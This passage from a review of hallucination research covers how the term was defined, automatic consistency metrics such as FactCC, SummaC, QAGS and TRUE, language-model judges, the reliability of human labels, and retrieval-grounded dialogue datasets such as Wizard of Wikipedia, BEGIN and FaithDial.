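The definitions had shifted by the time they reached a wider audience. Maynez and colleagues had defined an intrinsic hallucination as one that misrepresents material in the source. The 2022 survey by Ji and colleagues defined it as output that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic hallucination as output that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Some hallucinations in the Goldsmith summaries would therefore change category. "Former London mayoral candidate" is intrinsic for Maynez and colleagues but would be extrinsic under the survey's definition, because the article does not contradict it. "Nigel" would change from extrinsic to intrinsic, because the article gives the man's name as Zac.

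Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, criticized the definitions in Ji and colleagues' survey and a rival scheme for data-to-text systems by Ondřej Dušek and Zdeněk Kasner. In his example, a program has to express three facts about a place, which are that it is a restaurant, its food is Italian and its prices are low. "An affordable veggie Italian restaurant" adds a detail. "A veggie restaurant" adds the same detail and leaves out two of the three facts. Ji and colleagues' scheme classes both as extrinsic. Dušek and Kasner separated hallucination (the output does not follow from the input) from omission (the input does not follow from the output). But their scheme does not distinguish "a veggie restaurant" from "an affordable Norwegian restaurant", even though the second contradicts the input.

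Van Deemter combined the two schemes by checking entailment in both directions. If $I$ is the input, $O$ the output, and $I \models O$ means that $I$ entails $O$, there are five main cases:

- $I \models O$ and $O \models I$: the output matches the input.
- $I \models O$ but $O \not\models I$: the output is too weak, as in "an Italian restaurant".
- $I \not\models O$ but $O \models I$: the output is too strong, as in "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant".
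- Neither entails the other, and they are compatible: the two are logically independent, as in "a veggie restaurant".
- Neither entails the other, and $I \models \neg O$: they contradict each other, as in "an affordable Norwegian restaurant".

He also set apart outputs that are true whatever the input ("Italian or not") and outputs that contradict themselves ("a veggie steak restaurant").

The scheme fits tasks in which the output should express everything in the input. A summary should leave things out, so even the faithful BertS2S summary of the Goldsmith article would be "too weak". Van Deemter accepted that the second direction of the test needs changing for summaries, but once omissions no longer count, the difference between "too strong" and "independent" loses most of its importance, and so does his objection to Ji and colleagues' extrinsic class. For summaries, his argument mainly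 supports separating contradictions from additions.

Van Deemter listed other limits as well. "The cat is on the mat" would fall into the same class as "a veggie restaurant", since both are independent of the input. Taken literally, "wall-to-wall sunshine" in a weather report would count as a hallucination about walls. Entailment also doesn't cover what readers infer from omissions. If a forecast leaves out a coming hurricane, people will assume there is none, even though every sentence in it may be true. For open-ended uses of language models, where it is hard to say what the input is, he suggested borrowing from logics of belief and intention, which can describe lies and half-truths.

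### "Factuality" and "faithfulness" hallucination

Surveys of large language models changed the types again, because chatbots often answer without a source text. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which had circulated since 2023, distinguished output that conflicts with the user's input, the model's earlier output, or established facts. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) grouped the types under two headings.

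Their *factuality hallucination* is output that conflicts with real-world facts or that nobody can verify. For example, a model credits Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone, or says that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal there is no evidence for. A *faithfulness hallucination* is output that departs from the user's instructions, the supplied context or the model's own reasoning. In the examples, a model asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish answers the question instead, a summary places the source of the Nile in a mountain range when the supplied text places it in the Great Lakes region, and a solution goes from 2x = 8 to x = 3.

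Only the Nile example is unfaithful in the sense summarization researchers had used. The answer about France is true but ignores the instruction. "2016" has no obvious place in the new scheme because it is true and does not conflict with the article. The dispute over true additions therefore faded without being settled.

Later papers draw the line in different places. Zhang and colleagues counted all unverifiable content as hallucination to have a clear standard, but noted that many people would exempt, for example, an idea for a research paper. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) also counts correct statements that no item in the model's training data supports. Taken literally, this definition would cover a correct conclusion that a model drew by combining two documents. The definition is also nearly impossible to apply without access to the training data. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations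 in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the field still lacks an agreed scheme.

Some recent definitions also consider how confidently a system makes its claim. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, describe hallucination as stating incorrect "facts" with high confidence. The annotation rules for *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a hallucination-detection competition, classify an invented claim presented as fact as a hallucination, but a wrong answer expressed with doubt as only an error. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a benchmark for image descriptions, still counts any factual claim the image cannot verify as a hallucination, but it exempts phrases such as "it looks like" because expressing uncertainty is desirable. Maynez and colleagues' definition has no such exemption, so an unsupported guess counts as a hallucination even if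 the system presents it as a guess.

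## Automatic consistency metrics and how they were tested, 2019 to 2026

Trained annotators can find unsupported claims, but they are slow and expensive, and ROUGE misses many factual errors. So from 2019, researchers built *consistency metrics*, programs that score how well a source supports a generated text. Unlike ROUGE, these metrics don't need a reference summary.

In 2019, Ben Goodrich and colleagues proposed an early metric that reduced a summary and its source to triples of subject, relation and object, then calculated how many of the summary's triples matched the source's. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, explained that this matching can fail when the same fact is worded differently. "Obama was born in Hawaii" and "Hawaii is the birthplace of Obama" produce different triples unless the extraction program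 works from a fixed list of relations. Most later metrics used classifiers, entailment models or automatic question answering instead.

An example from *TRUE*, the 2022 collection of annotated datasets, shows the kind of error a metric has to detect. The source sentence calls Phyllis Schlafly "a leading figure in the US conservative movement" and says she died at home in Missouri at 92. The summary, "US conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly has died at the age of 87," gets only her age wrong.

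### Classifiers trained on artificial errors

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, trained a classifier called FactCC to label a summary sentence as consistent or inconsistent with an article. There was no large set of labeled summaries to train it on, so they made one from CNN/DailyMail articles:

1. A program picks a sentence from an article. The sentence counts as consistent, and so does a paraphrase that the program gets by translating it into another language and back.
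2. To make an inconsistent sentence, the program swaps a name, number or pronoun for another of the same kind, or adds or removes a "not". The replacement names and numbers come from the same article.
3. The program repeats or deletes a few words at random, to imitate the flaws of machine-written text.
4. BERT, the pretrained Google model, learns to predict the label from the sentence and the whole article.

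This produced about a million examples. The Schlafly error looks just like an artificial one, since a number swap would turn 92 into 87 if the article mentioned 87 elsewhere.

Kryściński and colleagues then tested FactCC on 503 real summary sentences they had labeled themselves. Its balanced accuracy was 74%. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on consistent texts and accuracy on inconsistent ones, so a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The same BERT model scored only 52% when they trained it on MNLI, a standard collection of entailment examples.

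FactCC did much worse on summaries from other datasets. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, measured a balanced accuracy of 76% on FactCC's own test set but only 59% on the FRANK annotations by Pagnoni and colleagues and 58% on the XSum annotations by Maynez and colleagues. One likely reason is that FactCC's artificial errors distort what is in the article and never add a new name, number or event, while most errors in XSum summaries were extrinsic. Kryściński and colleagues also found that the classifier mostly failed on violations of common sense, which are easy for people to spot but hard to produce by rule.

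### Entailment scores

NLI models predict whether one text entails another, so researchers tried using them to check summaries against their sources, but the first attempts worked poorly. In 2019, Tobias Falke and colleagues used NLI models to choose among candidate summaries. Laban and colleagues report that this could increase the number of errors, and they attribute the problem to text length. NLI models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences, while a news article may have 30 sentences or more.

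Their metric, SummaC, splits both texts into sentences and runs the NLI model on every pair. They illustrated it with a document of four sentences and a summary of three, the last of which had no support. Given the two complete texts, an NLI model put the probability of entailment at 0.91 and so missed the error. The sentence pairs gave these probabilities:

| | Document sentence 1 | Document sentence 2 | Document sentence 3 | Document sentence 4 |
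|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Summary sentence 2 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Summary sentence 3 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

SummaC takes the maximum of each row, because a summary sentence needs support from only one place in the document. The maxima are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, and their average gives the summary a score of 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, the score would be 0.985. The Schlafly example has one sentence on each side, so the score is the NLI model's probability for that pair. It should be close to zero, since she cannot have died at both 87 and 92.

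The method has trouble with a summary sentence that combines facts from two document sentences, because neither document sentence entails it alone. Taking the maximum also makes the score sensitive to a single mistake by the NLI model. Laban and colleagues therefore built a second version that replaces the maximum with a learned function of the whole row. It counts how many of the row's probabilities fall into each of 50 equal intervals, then combines the counts using weights learned from 10,000 of FactCC's artificial examples. This version's balanced accuracy averaged 74.4% over six datasets, compared with 72.1% for the maximum-then-average rule and 62.8% for FactCC.

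The length of the texts was probably only part of the earlier problem, since better training data raised the score about as much as splitting the texts into sentences did. When Laban and colleagues used an NLI model trained on MNLI alone, splitting raised the score of the maximum-then-average version from 56.4% to 70.3%. With a model also trained on VitaminC, a set of examples based on factual revisions to Wikipedia, it scored 72.1% with or without splitting.

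### Question generation and answering

Another family of metrics checks whether the source and the summary give the same answers to the same questions. For the Schlafly summary, the four steps might go like this:

1. A program picks out names, noun phrases and other key details in the summary, and a model writes a question for each. For "87" the question could be "At what age did Phyllis Schlafly die?"
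2. A question-answering model looks for the answer in the source and finds "92".
3. The metric compares the two answers. "87" and "92" have no words in common, so this question scores 0.
4. The metric averages the scores for all the questions.

Suppose there are two more questions. "Who has died?" gets the same name from both texts and scores 1. "Who was Phyllis Schlafly?" gets "US conservative activist" from the summary and "a leading figure in the US conservative movement" from the source. These answers agree, but their F1 score is 0.44 if the comparison ignores articles such as "the". The summary's average score across the three questions is then 0.48, which is lowered by a fair paraphrase as well as by the wrong age.

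The four best-known metrics of this type differ in how they generate questions and check answers. In FEQA (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020), a model answers the questions from the source, and the metric compares its answers with the original words in the summary. QAGS, introduced in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020), has a model answer up to 20 questions twice, once from the source and once from the summary. QuestEval also generates questions from the source and looks for the answers in the summary. This rewards a summary for covering the important points, so a faithful summary can lose marks for what it leaves out. Q², designed for dialogue systems, uses an NLI model to compare answers instead of counting shared words, which should help with paraphrases like the one above.

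Metrics based on question answering are easy to interpret because a mismatched pair of answers points to the part of the summary that is wrong. But they are slow, and Laban and colleagues found that FEQA and QuestEval processed 20 to 40 articles a minute, while SummaC processed about 430 on the same hardware.

Wang and colleagues found that QAGS had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgments of consistency on CNN/DailyMail summaries, compared with 0.30 for the best alternative they tried. On XSum its correlation was only 0.17, against 0.13 for ROUGE-1, even though they had made the test easier by putting each article's introductory sentence back into the source. Durmus and colleagues reported that FEQA was the only metric in their comparison that correlated with human scores on XSum. But when Laban and colleagues tested FEQA on the XSum annotations by Maynez and colleagues, its balanced accuracy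 was 56%, only a little above chance.

### Why system-level correlation misleads

Researchers often tested a metric by *system-level correlation*. They averaged its scores and the human ratings for each summarizer, then checked whether summarizers with higher average scores also had higher average ratings. This shows whether a metric can rank systems, but it is a weak test of whether the metric can pick out a bad summary.

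A metric can have a system-level correlation of 1 with accuracy and still fail to separate a system's summaries with errors from those without them. Suppose three summarizers each write 100 summaries, with errors in 10, 30 and 50 of them respectively. If a metric gives every summary by the first system 0.9, every summary by the second 0.7 and every summary by the third 0.5, its averages match the systems' true accuracy, but all summaries by the same system get the same score.

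*TRUE* therefore used a different measure, ROC AUC, which is based on individual texts. To use a metric as a filter, someone has to choose a threshold and reject every text that scores below it. A high threshold catches more inconsistent texts but also rejects more consistent ones. The ROC curve plots one rate against the other for every possible threshold, and AUC is the area under the curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen consistent text $c$ gets a higher score $s$ than a randomly chosen inconsistent text $i$, with ties counting as half:

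$$\text{AUC} = P(s(c) > s(i)) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s(c) = s(i))$$

A perfect metric has an AUC of 1 and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, or 100 and 50 on the scale that *TRUE* uses. The useless metric gets 50 on the summaries of any one system but 71 on all 300 together, because the system that wrote a summary is still a clue to whether it has errors. So even AUC can overstate how good a metric is when a dataset mixes strong and weak systems.

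AUC does not measure whether one threshold works everywhere. *WeCheck* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed that metrics with similar overall performance can distribute their scores very differently. An NLI model gave mostly very high or very low scores, while SummaC's only confident scores were low ones. A user therefore has to choose a threshold for each metric, and perhaps for each kind of text.

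### The results of TRUE

*TRUE* contains about 105,000 pairs of texts in 11 datasets. Five of the datasets come from summarization, three from dialogue, two from fact verification and one from paraphrasing. The averages below leave out the two fact-verification datasets because SummaC's NLI model was trained on examples from both. The table also gives scores on three of the datasets: the XSum annotations by Maynez and colleagues, the dialogue dataset BEGIN, and PAWS, which contains pairs of sentences with very similar wording but often different meanings.

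| Metric | XSum | BEGIN | PAWS | Average of nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of the next three | 76.6 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 86.0 |
| Entailment, whole text | 77.9 | 82.6 | 86.4 | 81.5 |
| SummaC | 71.3 | 82.0 | 88.2 | 81.4 |
| Q² | 68.7 | 79.7 | 89.7 | 80.7 |
| QuestEval | 65.3 | 84.1 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| FactCC | 59.4 | 64.4 | 64.0 | 66.7 |
| Token overlap with the source | 46.2 | 86.4 | 51.1 | 63.8 |

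Token overlap did worse than chance on XSum but beat the three best metrics on BEGIN. Unsupported replies in BEGIN shared far fewer words with their sources than supported ones, so counting shared words was enough to tell them apart. A metric tested only on BEGIN could score very well there and still be nearly useless on PAWS.

The three best metrics had almost the same average score, but they used models of different sizes. The whole-text entailment model and Q² both ran on versions of T5, a Google language model, with 11 billion parameters, while SummaC did about as well with a much smaller NLI model. With a smaller T5, the entailment model's average dropped from 81.5 to 76.8. The researchers tested QuestEval in its published form, so some of Q²'s nine-point lead over it may come from model size rather than the way Q² compares answers.

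The ensemble averages the scores of the three best metrics for each text. It was correct in 25,761 cases where at least one of the three was wrong, and in 85% of those cases only one metric was wrong. It therefore works much like a majority vote, which helps because the metrics tend to make different mistakes.

### What the best metrics got wrong

*TRUE* reports a manual check of the human labels used to test metrics. The label was wrong in 35 of 80 examples that all three of the best metrics had misclassified, in 27 of 100 that one or two of them had misclassified, and in 10 of 100 chosen at random. A label is therefore worth checking when several good metrics disagree with it, and the paper suggests using metrics to clean up training data. Even ten wrong labels in 100 make it hard to interpret a difference of a point or two between metrics.

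Some of the other failures were real:

- *Long sources.* The three metrics did worse when the source was longer than 200 words. The decline was moderate, however, and the whole-text entailment model and Q² still had an AUC above 82.5 on sources of more than 500 words.
- *A small error in a mostly correct text.* This accounted for 21 of the 180 examples. In one, French police had questioned the politician François Fillon and his wife over claims that she had been paid for fake work. The summary got nearly everything right but said the claims were that she had "worked illegally".
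- *Personal statements in dialogue.* A chatbot said it had never heard of stamps and then correctly explained what philately is. No source could support the first half of this reply, and it was not meant as a factual claim about the subject, but the metrics treated it as unsupported. Ten of 62 dialogue replies had this problem.

Averaging makes small errors easier to miss. Q² generates several questions about the Fillon summary, and most have the same answer in both texts. SummaC has the same weakness with long summaries, because one sentence with a score near zero hardly changes an average over ten. Taking the minimum instead would catch such errors, but a single mistake by the metric would be enough to reject a good text.

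### Smaller checkers

Running an 11-billion-parameter model on every output takes a lot of compute, and both the NLI models and FactCC were trained on text unlike machine summaries. Wu and colleagues addressed both problems with WeCheck, a 435-million-parameter model trained on the actual output of summarizers and dialogue systems.

WeCheck had no human labels for the generated texts it trained on, so it used scores from SummaC, a question-answering metric, and an NLI model. A very high score labeled a text "consistent", a very low one labeled it "inconsistent", and a score in between gave no label. A statistical model estimated how reliable each of the three was from the pattern of agreement and disagreement among them, and combined their labels into a probability that the text was consistent. After some initial training on ordinary NLI data, WeCheck learned to predict these probabilities.

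WeCheck averaged 84.8 on the nine datasets, above the 11-billion-parameter entailment model's 81.5 but below the ensemble's 86.0. It was up to 30 times faster than earlier metrics. Some of the gain may come from test material that resembled its training data, which included PAWS examples and output from summarizers trained on XSum and CNN/DailyMail, the same collections behind *TRUE*'s summarization datasets.

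MiniCheck, a small checker from 2024, was again trained on artificial examples, this time written by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Some of these examples require combining information from several sentences, which SummaC handles poorly because it compares single sentences. The MiniCheck paper also introduced LLM-AggreFact, a successor to AggreFact, which had pooled earlier sets of labeled summaries. Newer collections such as FaithBench (2025) focus on summaries by modern language models, which make fewer of the crude errors common in older datasets.

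### Language models as judges

Researchers can also prompt a general-purpose language model to check a text directly. TruthfulQA (2021) had already used a language model trained to grade answers, though for truth rather than support from a source. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, searched papers from major NLP conferences and journals and found that the number of hallucination papers using language models as judges grew from one in 2023 to 40 in 2024, still only about 5% of that year's papers on hallucination.

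In a typical version, from *HalluScan* (2026), the prompt tells the judge to split a response into separate claims and decide whether each one has support. The score is

$$\text{Faith} = \frac{\text{number of supported claims}}{\text{number of claims}}.$$

A judge could split the Schlafly summary into three claims: that she was a US conservative activist, that she has died, and that she was 87. Only the last is unsupported, so the score is 0.67. A long, otherwise accurate response with one serious error would score close to 1.

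The wording of the prompt also determines what the judge measures. *HalluScan* prompts the judge to use both the supplied context and general knowledge. A judge following that prompt could accept the correct but unsupported "2016" in the summary of the Goldsmith article, and the result would then mix faithfulness with factuality.

According to *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), earlier studies found that these judges overlook factual errors in summaries, prefer longer responses, favor their own output and are influenced by the order of the options. *HalluScan* tries to limit such effects by shuffling the claims and giving the judge explicit criteria for each rating. Length and order should matter less when a judge gives a yes-or-no answer about one claim than when it picks the better of two summaries, but the judge can still miss an error after a summary is split into claims.

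Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, measured how often five open-weight models misjudged single sentences. A human annotator labeled 492 sentences from 100 summaries in four datasets without seeing the models' answers. The most accurate judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset. Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on as many as 29%. These models are fairly small, and Zhang and colleagues note that larger or proprietary ones may be more reliable. The annotator will also have made some mistakes.

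Even low error rates add up over a long text. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects one supported sentence in ten, its mistakes are independent, and one rejected sentence is enough to fail a summary. The judge will then fail 57% of fully supported eight-sentence summaries. Summaries in DiverSumm, one of the four datasets, average between eight and nine sentences.

### How reliable the human labels are

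All these tests treat human judgments as the standard, but people often disagree about consistency. Kryściński and colleagues gave up on using crowd workers to label FactCC's test data because agreement was too low. In a later experiment, the workers' agreement (kappa) was just 0.16. When a version of FactCC highlighted the relevant passages, kappa rose to 0.25 and the work went 21% faster. The highlights might have made the workers more accurate, or just steered them all towards the model's answer.

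Annotators also agree less when a summary rephrases more of its source. For summaries by one system that Durmus and colleagues studied, an average of 95% of annotators chose the majority answer about faithfulness on CNN/DailyMail, where much of the wording comes straight from the article, compared with 70% on XSum. Automatic metrics do worse on XSum too, perhaps partly because the labels are less reliable.

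It is often impossible to tell how good a set of labels is. Schmidtová and colleagues examined 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024, and 27 of them gave no figure for agreement between annotators. Of the rest, 20 reported high agreement, 15 medium and only two low. The survey suggests that researchers with poor agreement may have chosen not to report it. Only 22 of the 64 evaluations described quality control, such as a pilot study or training for the annotators, and six included examples in their instructions. Schmidtová and colleagues asked reviewers to stop rejecting papers for low agreement when the researchers had taken proper care, since some cases are ambiguous.

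Zhang and colleagues tested whether human labels were systematically too lenient. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful, but many datasets have only one overall label per summary, and a hurried annotator might accept a summary that is mostly right. The researchers had the five judges label every sentence as 1 (faithful) or 0 (unfaithful). They combined these labels using either the minimum, which follows the strict definition, or the mean, which gives partial credit, and checked which correlated better with the human labels.

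The mean did better than the minimum for all five judges on HaluEval and on AggreFact-Other, a set of summaries from sources other than CNN/DailyMail. With Qwen3-32B, the correlation on HaluEval was 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum. On each of the other two datasets, the mean did better for three of the five judges, though only slightly in several cases. Since a judge's mistakes hurt the minimum more than the mean, Zhang and colleagues calculated how many mistakes it would take to explain the pattern, and all five judges made fewer.

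The correlations alone are not conclusive, because the differences clearly exceed sampling error only on HaluEval. Many of the errors there were bits of website text left in the CNN/DailyMail reference summaries, which may reflect the dataset more than how people judge summaries.

A manual check gave more direct evidence of labelling errors. Zhang and colleagues collected summaries labelled "faithful" that contained at least one sentence all five judges rejected. These made up 40% of the "faithful" summaries in AggreFact-Other, 14% in HaluEval, 7% in DiverSumm and 2% in the CNN/DailyMail part of AggreFact. An annotator reviewed 78 of the rejected sentences and agreed that 61 were unsupported. The rate of labelling errors evidently varies widely between datasets, so a metric's apparent accuracy depends on which dataset's labels it is tested against.

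If annotators accept summaries that are mostly right, a lenient metric can match their judgments better than a strict one that finds more errors. Labeling each sentence separately is one way to avoid this. Wang and colleagues collected such labels in 2020 but averaged them into one human score per summary. That score gave partial credit, as did QAGS, the metric they were testing, which averages over questions. *TRUE* later used the same labels but counted a summary as consistent only if every sentence was. Even sentence labels can miss errors, because a sentence may contain several claims. Zhang and colleagues broke sentences down further in two other datasets and found unsupported claims in some that people had marked as faithful.

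## Dialogue systems that ignored their sources, 2019 to 2022

### Wizards and apprentices

A summarizer only has to convey its document, but people also want a chatbot to be enjoyable to talk to. *Knowledge-grounded* dialogue systems are chatbots that base their replies on a source. Researchers trained them on conversations between people, who often gave opinions and talked about themselves.

Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018), in *Wizard of Wikipedia*, had pairs of crowd workers chat about topics such as Gouda cheese and bowling, and collected 22,311 conversations. One worker played the "apprentice", a curious learner, and the other played the "wizard", who knew the subject. Each exchange went as follows:

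1. The apprentice sends a message.
2. A search program shows the wizard some paragraphs from Wikipedia, about 61 sentences on average, which the apprentice cannot see.
3. The wizard picks the one sentence most relevant to the reply, or marks that no sentence was useful.
4. The wizard writes the reply.

The chosen sentence is the source for the reply. The researchers' aim was to train a program that could take the wizard's place.

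Wizard of Wikipedia instructed its wizards not to simply parrot the text but to present it in a fun and engaging way. In a conversation about lifeguards, the apprentice asked how the wizard knew so much. The wizard replied that they had spent time around beaches and were not a very strong swimmer. No sentence in Wikipedia could support this reply, but it was a normal answer to the question.

One of the systems that Dinan and colleagues built chose its replies from the training conversations. In a chat about toga parties, it produced "I usually make my toga out of a bed sheet and wear my sandals." This may have been true of the worker who wrote it, but it was false when a program reused it. On topics that also appeared in training, users rated how much they liked talking to this system at 3.43 out of 5 on average. A system that wrote its own replies averaged 2.92, although its replies shared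 more words with Wikipedia. The ratings do not show whether users enjoyed the invented experiences, but including them would lower a system's rating only if users objected.

### Retrieval

Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, tried to make chatbots more accurate by having them look up information. A model without retrieval has only what its weights retain from training. When the researchers asked GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, about the machine learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho, the output wrongly described him as a former Go champion.

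The systems had a *retriever*, which found relevant passages, and a *generator*, which wrote the reply. The retriever used one network to convert the conversation into a vector, a list of numbers, and another to convert every passage in a copy of Wikipedia in advance. It scored each passage by the dot product of the two vectors, which tended to be higher for relevant passages, and usually kept the best five. The generator then received the conversation and these passages.

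In one design, *RAG-Token* (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation), the system combines the passages afresh at each token. For a conversation $x$, a set of retrieved passages $Z$ and a reply $y$ of $T$ tokens,

$$P(y \mid x) \approx \prod_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{z \in Z} P(z \mid x)\, P(y_t \mid y_1 \ldots y_{t-1}, x, z).$$

Suppose the system is about to give the footballer Thierry Henry's birth year, 1977. The retriever gives a passage about Henry a weight of 0.8 and a passage about another player 0.2. If the generator assigns "1977" a probability of 0.9 with Henry's passage and 0.05 with the other, the combined probability is 0.73. Because the retriever's weights are part of the formula, training can also improve the choice of passages. Another design, *Fusion-in-Decoder*, encodes each passage separately with the conversation, then gives the generator all the results at once.

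Researchers in the lab judged 100 responses from each system on topics that had not come up in training. They found factual errors in 68.2% of responses from BART without retrieval, 17.0% from RAG-Token with five passages, and 7.9% from the best system, which combined Fusion-in-Decoder with a retriever from RAG training. Chance cannot explain a fall of 60 percentage points, although judges from outside the lab would have made the result more convincing. The judges found 78.0% of the best system's responses engaging, compared with 85.5% for BART alone.

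The error rate rose to 21.5% for RAG-Token and 19.8% for the best system when they retrieved 25 passages instead of five. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Cause-Effect Look at Alleviating Hallucination of Knowledge-grounded Dialogue Generation*, argue that irrelevant passages, and even irrelevant details in a correct passage, can lead a model to make things up.

Shuster and colleagues asked judges whether any of the output was factually incorrect, so they measured truth rather than faithfulness. That judgment can depend on the date. One reply called Henry the current manager of the French club Monaco, which was correct according to the researchers' copy of Wikipedia, but he had since left the job.

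### The BEGIN labels

Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, measured support from the source instead. Their benchmark, BEGIN, contains about 12,000 responses from four dialogue systems. They trained each system separately on Wizard of Wikipedia and two other collections of human conversations, CMU-DoG, which is about films, and TopicalChat, which covers many subjects. Three annotators read each response with its source passage and chose one of three labels:

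- *Fully attributable*: the passage supports all the information in the response.
- *Not attributable*: the passage cannot verify some of the information, whether or not it is true. The instructions included "personal stories/opinions" here.
- *Generic*: the response is too vague to convey any information, as in "I don't know about that".

According to one passage, Ringo Starr and George Carlin had narrated *Thomas the Tank Engine*, and there were over 750 episodes of *Pokémon*. A system gave a response that was not attributable to the passage, claiming that *Pokémon* first appeared on television in 1952, that Starr had created it, and that Carlin had directed it.

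The researchers included the generic label so that a metric would penalize an admission of ignorance less than a misleading claim. In a pilot study, they had also tried to divide the unattributable responses into contradictions, unsupported additions and off-topic remarks, but found the boundaries too hard to define. Summarization researchers had similar trouble separating intrinsic from extrinsic errors.

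About 70% of the responses were not attributable, and automatic metrics had difficulty finding them. On average, every metric the researchers examined for this effect scored unsupported responses that copied long stretches of the passage higher than supported ones that paraphrased it. Word overlap had looked strong on BEGIN examples in *TRUE*, but it is evidently unreliable for responses like the Pokémon one, which reuse the right names in the wrong roles. Q², the metric based on question answering, was the only one that still clearly separated supported from unsupported paraphrases.

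### The audit of human conversations

Most researchers had tried to reduce hallucination by changing the model. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, instead checked the training conversations for hallucinations. They used labels similar to BEGIN's but separated full from partial hallucination. They also added the label *uncooperative* for responses that the passage supports but don't suit the conversation. In one example, a person who could not find a job was thinking of retraining as a counselor and asked, "What do you do?" The wizard answered with a sentence on how marketing creates and keeps customers.

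Two annotators with a background in linguistics judged 200 randomly chosen wizard replies. They found that 19.7% were fully hallucinated and 42.3% partly, for a total of 62.0%. Four crowd workers then labeled 4,000 replies and found a rate of 74.4%. The first two annotators found rates similar to their earlier result in the other two collections, with 66.5% for CMU-DoG and 63.9% for TopicalChat.

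These figures do not mean that most of the replies were false. The most common type of hallucination in all three collections was *disclosure*, the study's term for personal opinions, feelings and experiences. It accounted for 50.9% of the hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia. Wizards also added facts from their own knowledge, some of which were true.

The same linguists judged 200 responses from each of three systems trained on the conversations. GPT-2 received the passage and the conversation as ordinary text. DoHA, a system based on BART, processed the passage and the conversation separately. CTRL was a version of GPT-2 with special tokens that steered it towards the source. In training, these tokens indicated whether a reply used an objective voice, how much of the passage's wording it shared, and whether the passage entailed it. At test time, the researchers could then request objective,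 supported replies. The results for Wizard of Wikipedia, in percentages, were:

| Responses by | Fully hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | Total hallucinated | Supported and cooperative | Supported but uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human wizards | 19.7 | 42.3 | 62.0 | 24.1 | 8.5 |
| GPT-2 | 66.0 | 15.2 | 81.2 | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| DoHA | 39.6 | 28.9 | 68.5 | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| CTRL | 31.0 | 5.0 | 36.0 | 19.5 | 42.0 |

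The remaining responses were generic.

CTRL had by far the lowest hallucination rate, but 42.0% of its responses were uncooperative. Most of these copied large parts of the passage without adapting them to the conversation. When a user asked what it thought about cinematography, CTRL began with "You're right" and then repeated the passage's definition almost word for word. On faithfulness alone, CTRL would have looked much better than the human wizards, but its share of responses that were both supported and cooperative was lower than theirs, though higher than GPT-2's.

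### What amplification means

Dziri and colleagues say that a model *amplifies* hallucination when it hallucinates more often than the people it learned from. A model that perfectly reproduced the patterns of its training conversations would hallucinate at about the human rate. GPT-2's rate was 19.2 percentage points higher on Wizard of Wikipedia and about 15 points higher on each of the other collections. (The paper describes the 19.2 points as an increase in full hallucination, but its table shows that they refer to the total. Full hallucination rose by 46.3 points.)

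The linguists judged the models' responses and may have been less strict than the crowd workers, so the crowd workers' 74.4% is the wrong baseline for this comparison. The linguists' figures are also imperfectly matched, because the human replies came from the training conversations and the models' responses came from the test set. The evidence is weaker for the other systems. DoHA's rate on Wizard of Wikipedia was only 6.5 points above the human rate, which could be chance in samples of 200. CTRL's rates on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat were within 1.3 points of the human rates.

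Dziri and colleagues suggested four causes for GPT-2's amplification of hallucination but tested none of them. The four were *exposure bias* (the model is never trained to continue its own text), the sensitivity of maximum likelihood training to bad examples, the decoding method, and behavior learned in pretraining. They used nucleus sampling for all three systems, so their results do not show how much of the increase came from the sampling.

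The choice of decoding method can make a large difference to how often a dialogue system hallucinates. In *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems*, Das, Saha and Srihari (2023) tested a version of GPT-2 that took its facts from a knowledge graph, a database of links between people, films and other items. With beam search, 20.6% of its responses contained a hallucination, compared with 31.6% and 36.9% for two settings of nucleus sampling.

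### Rewriting the conversations

One solution was to correct the human replies that chatbots learned from. For *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022), trained crowd workers edited 5,649 of the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations. They removed whatever the passage did not support and paraphrased the passage instead of copying it. If the passage did not answer a question, they had to say so in the reply and then offer something relevant. They changed 84.7% of the wizards' replies.

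In one conversation, a person who was afraid of sharks asked whether the wizard surfed. In the original version, the wizard said it "absolutely" loved surfing. In the edited version, it said that it was only a virtual bot and could not surf, that it was sorry to hear about the fear of sharks, and then described how surfers ride waves. Editors also had to change some of the other speaker's messages, such as a question about where the wizard liked to surf.

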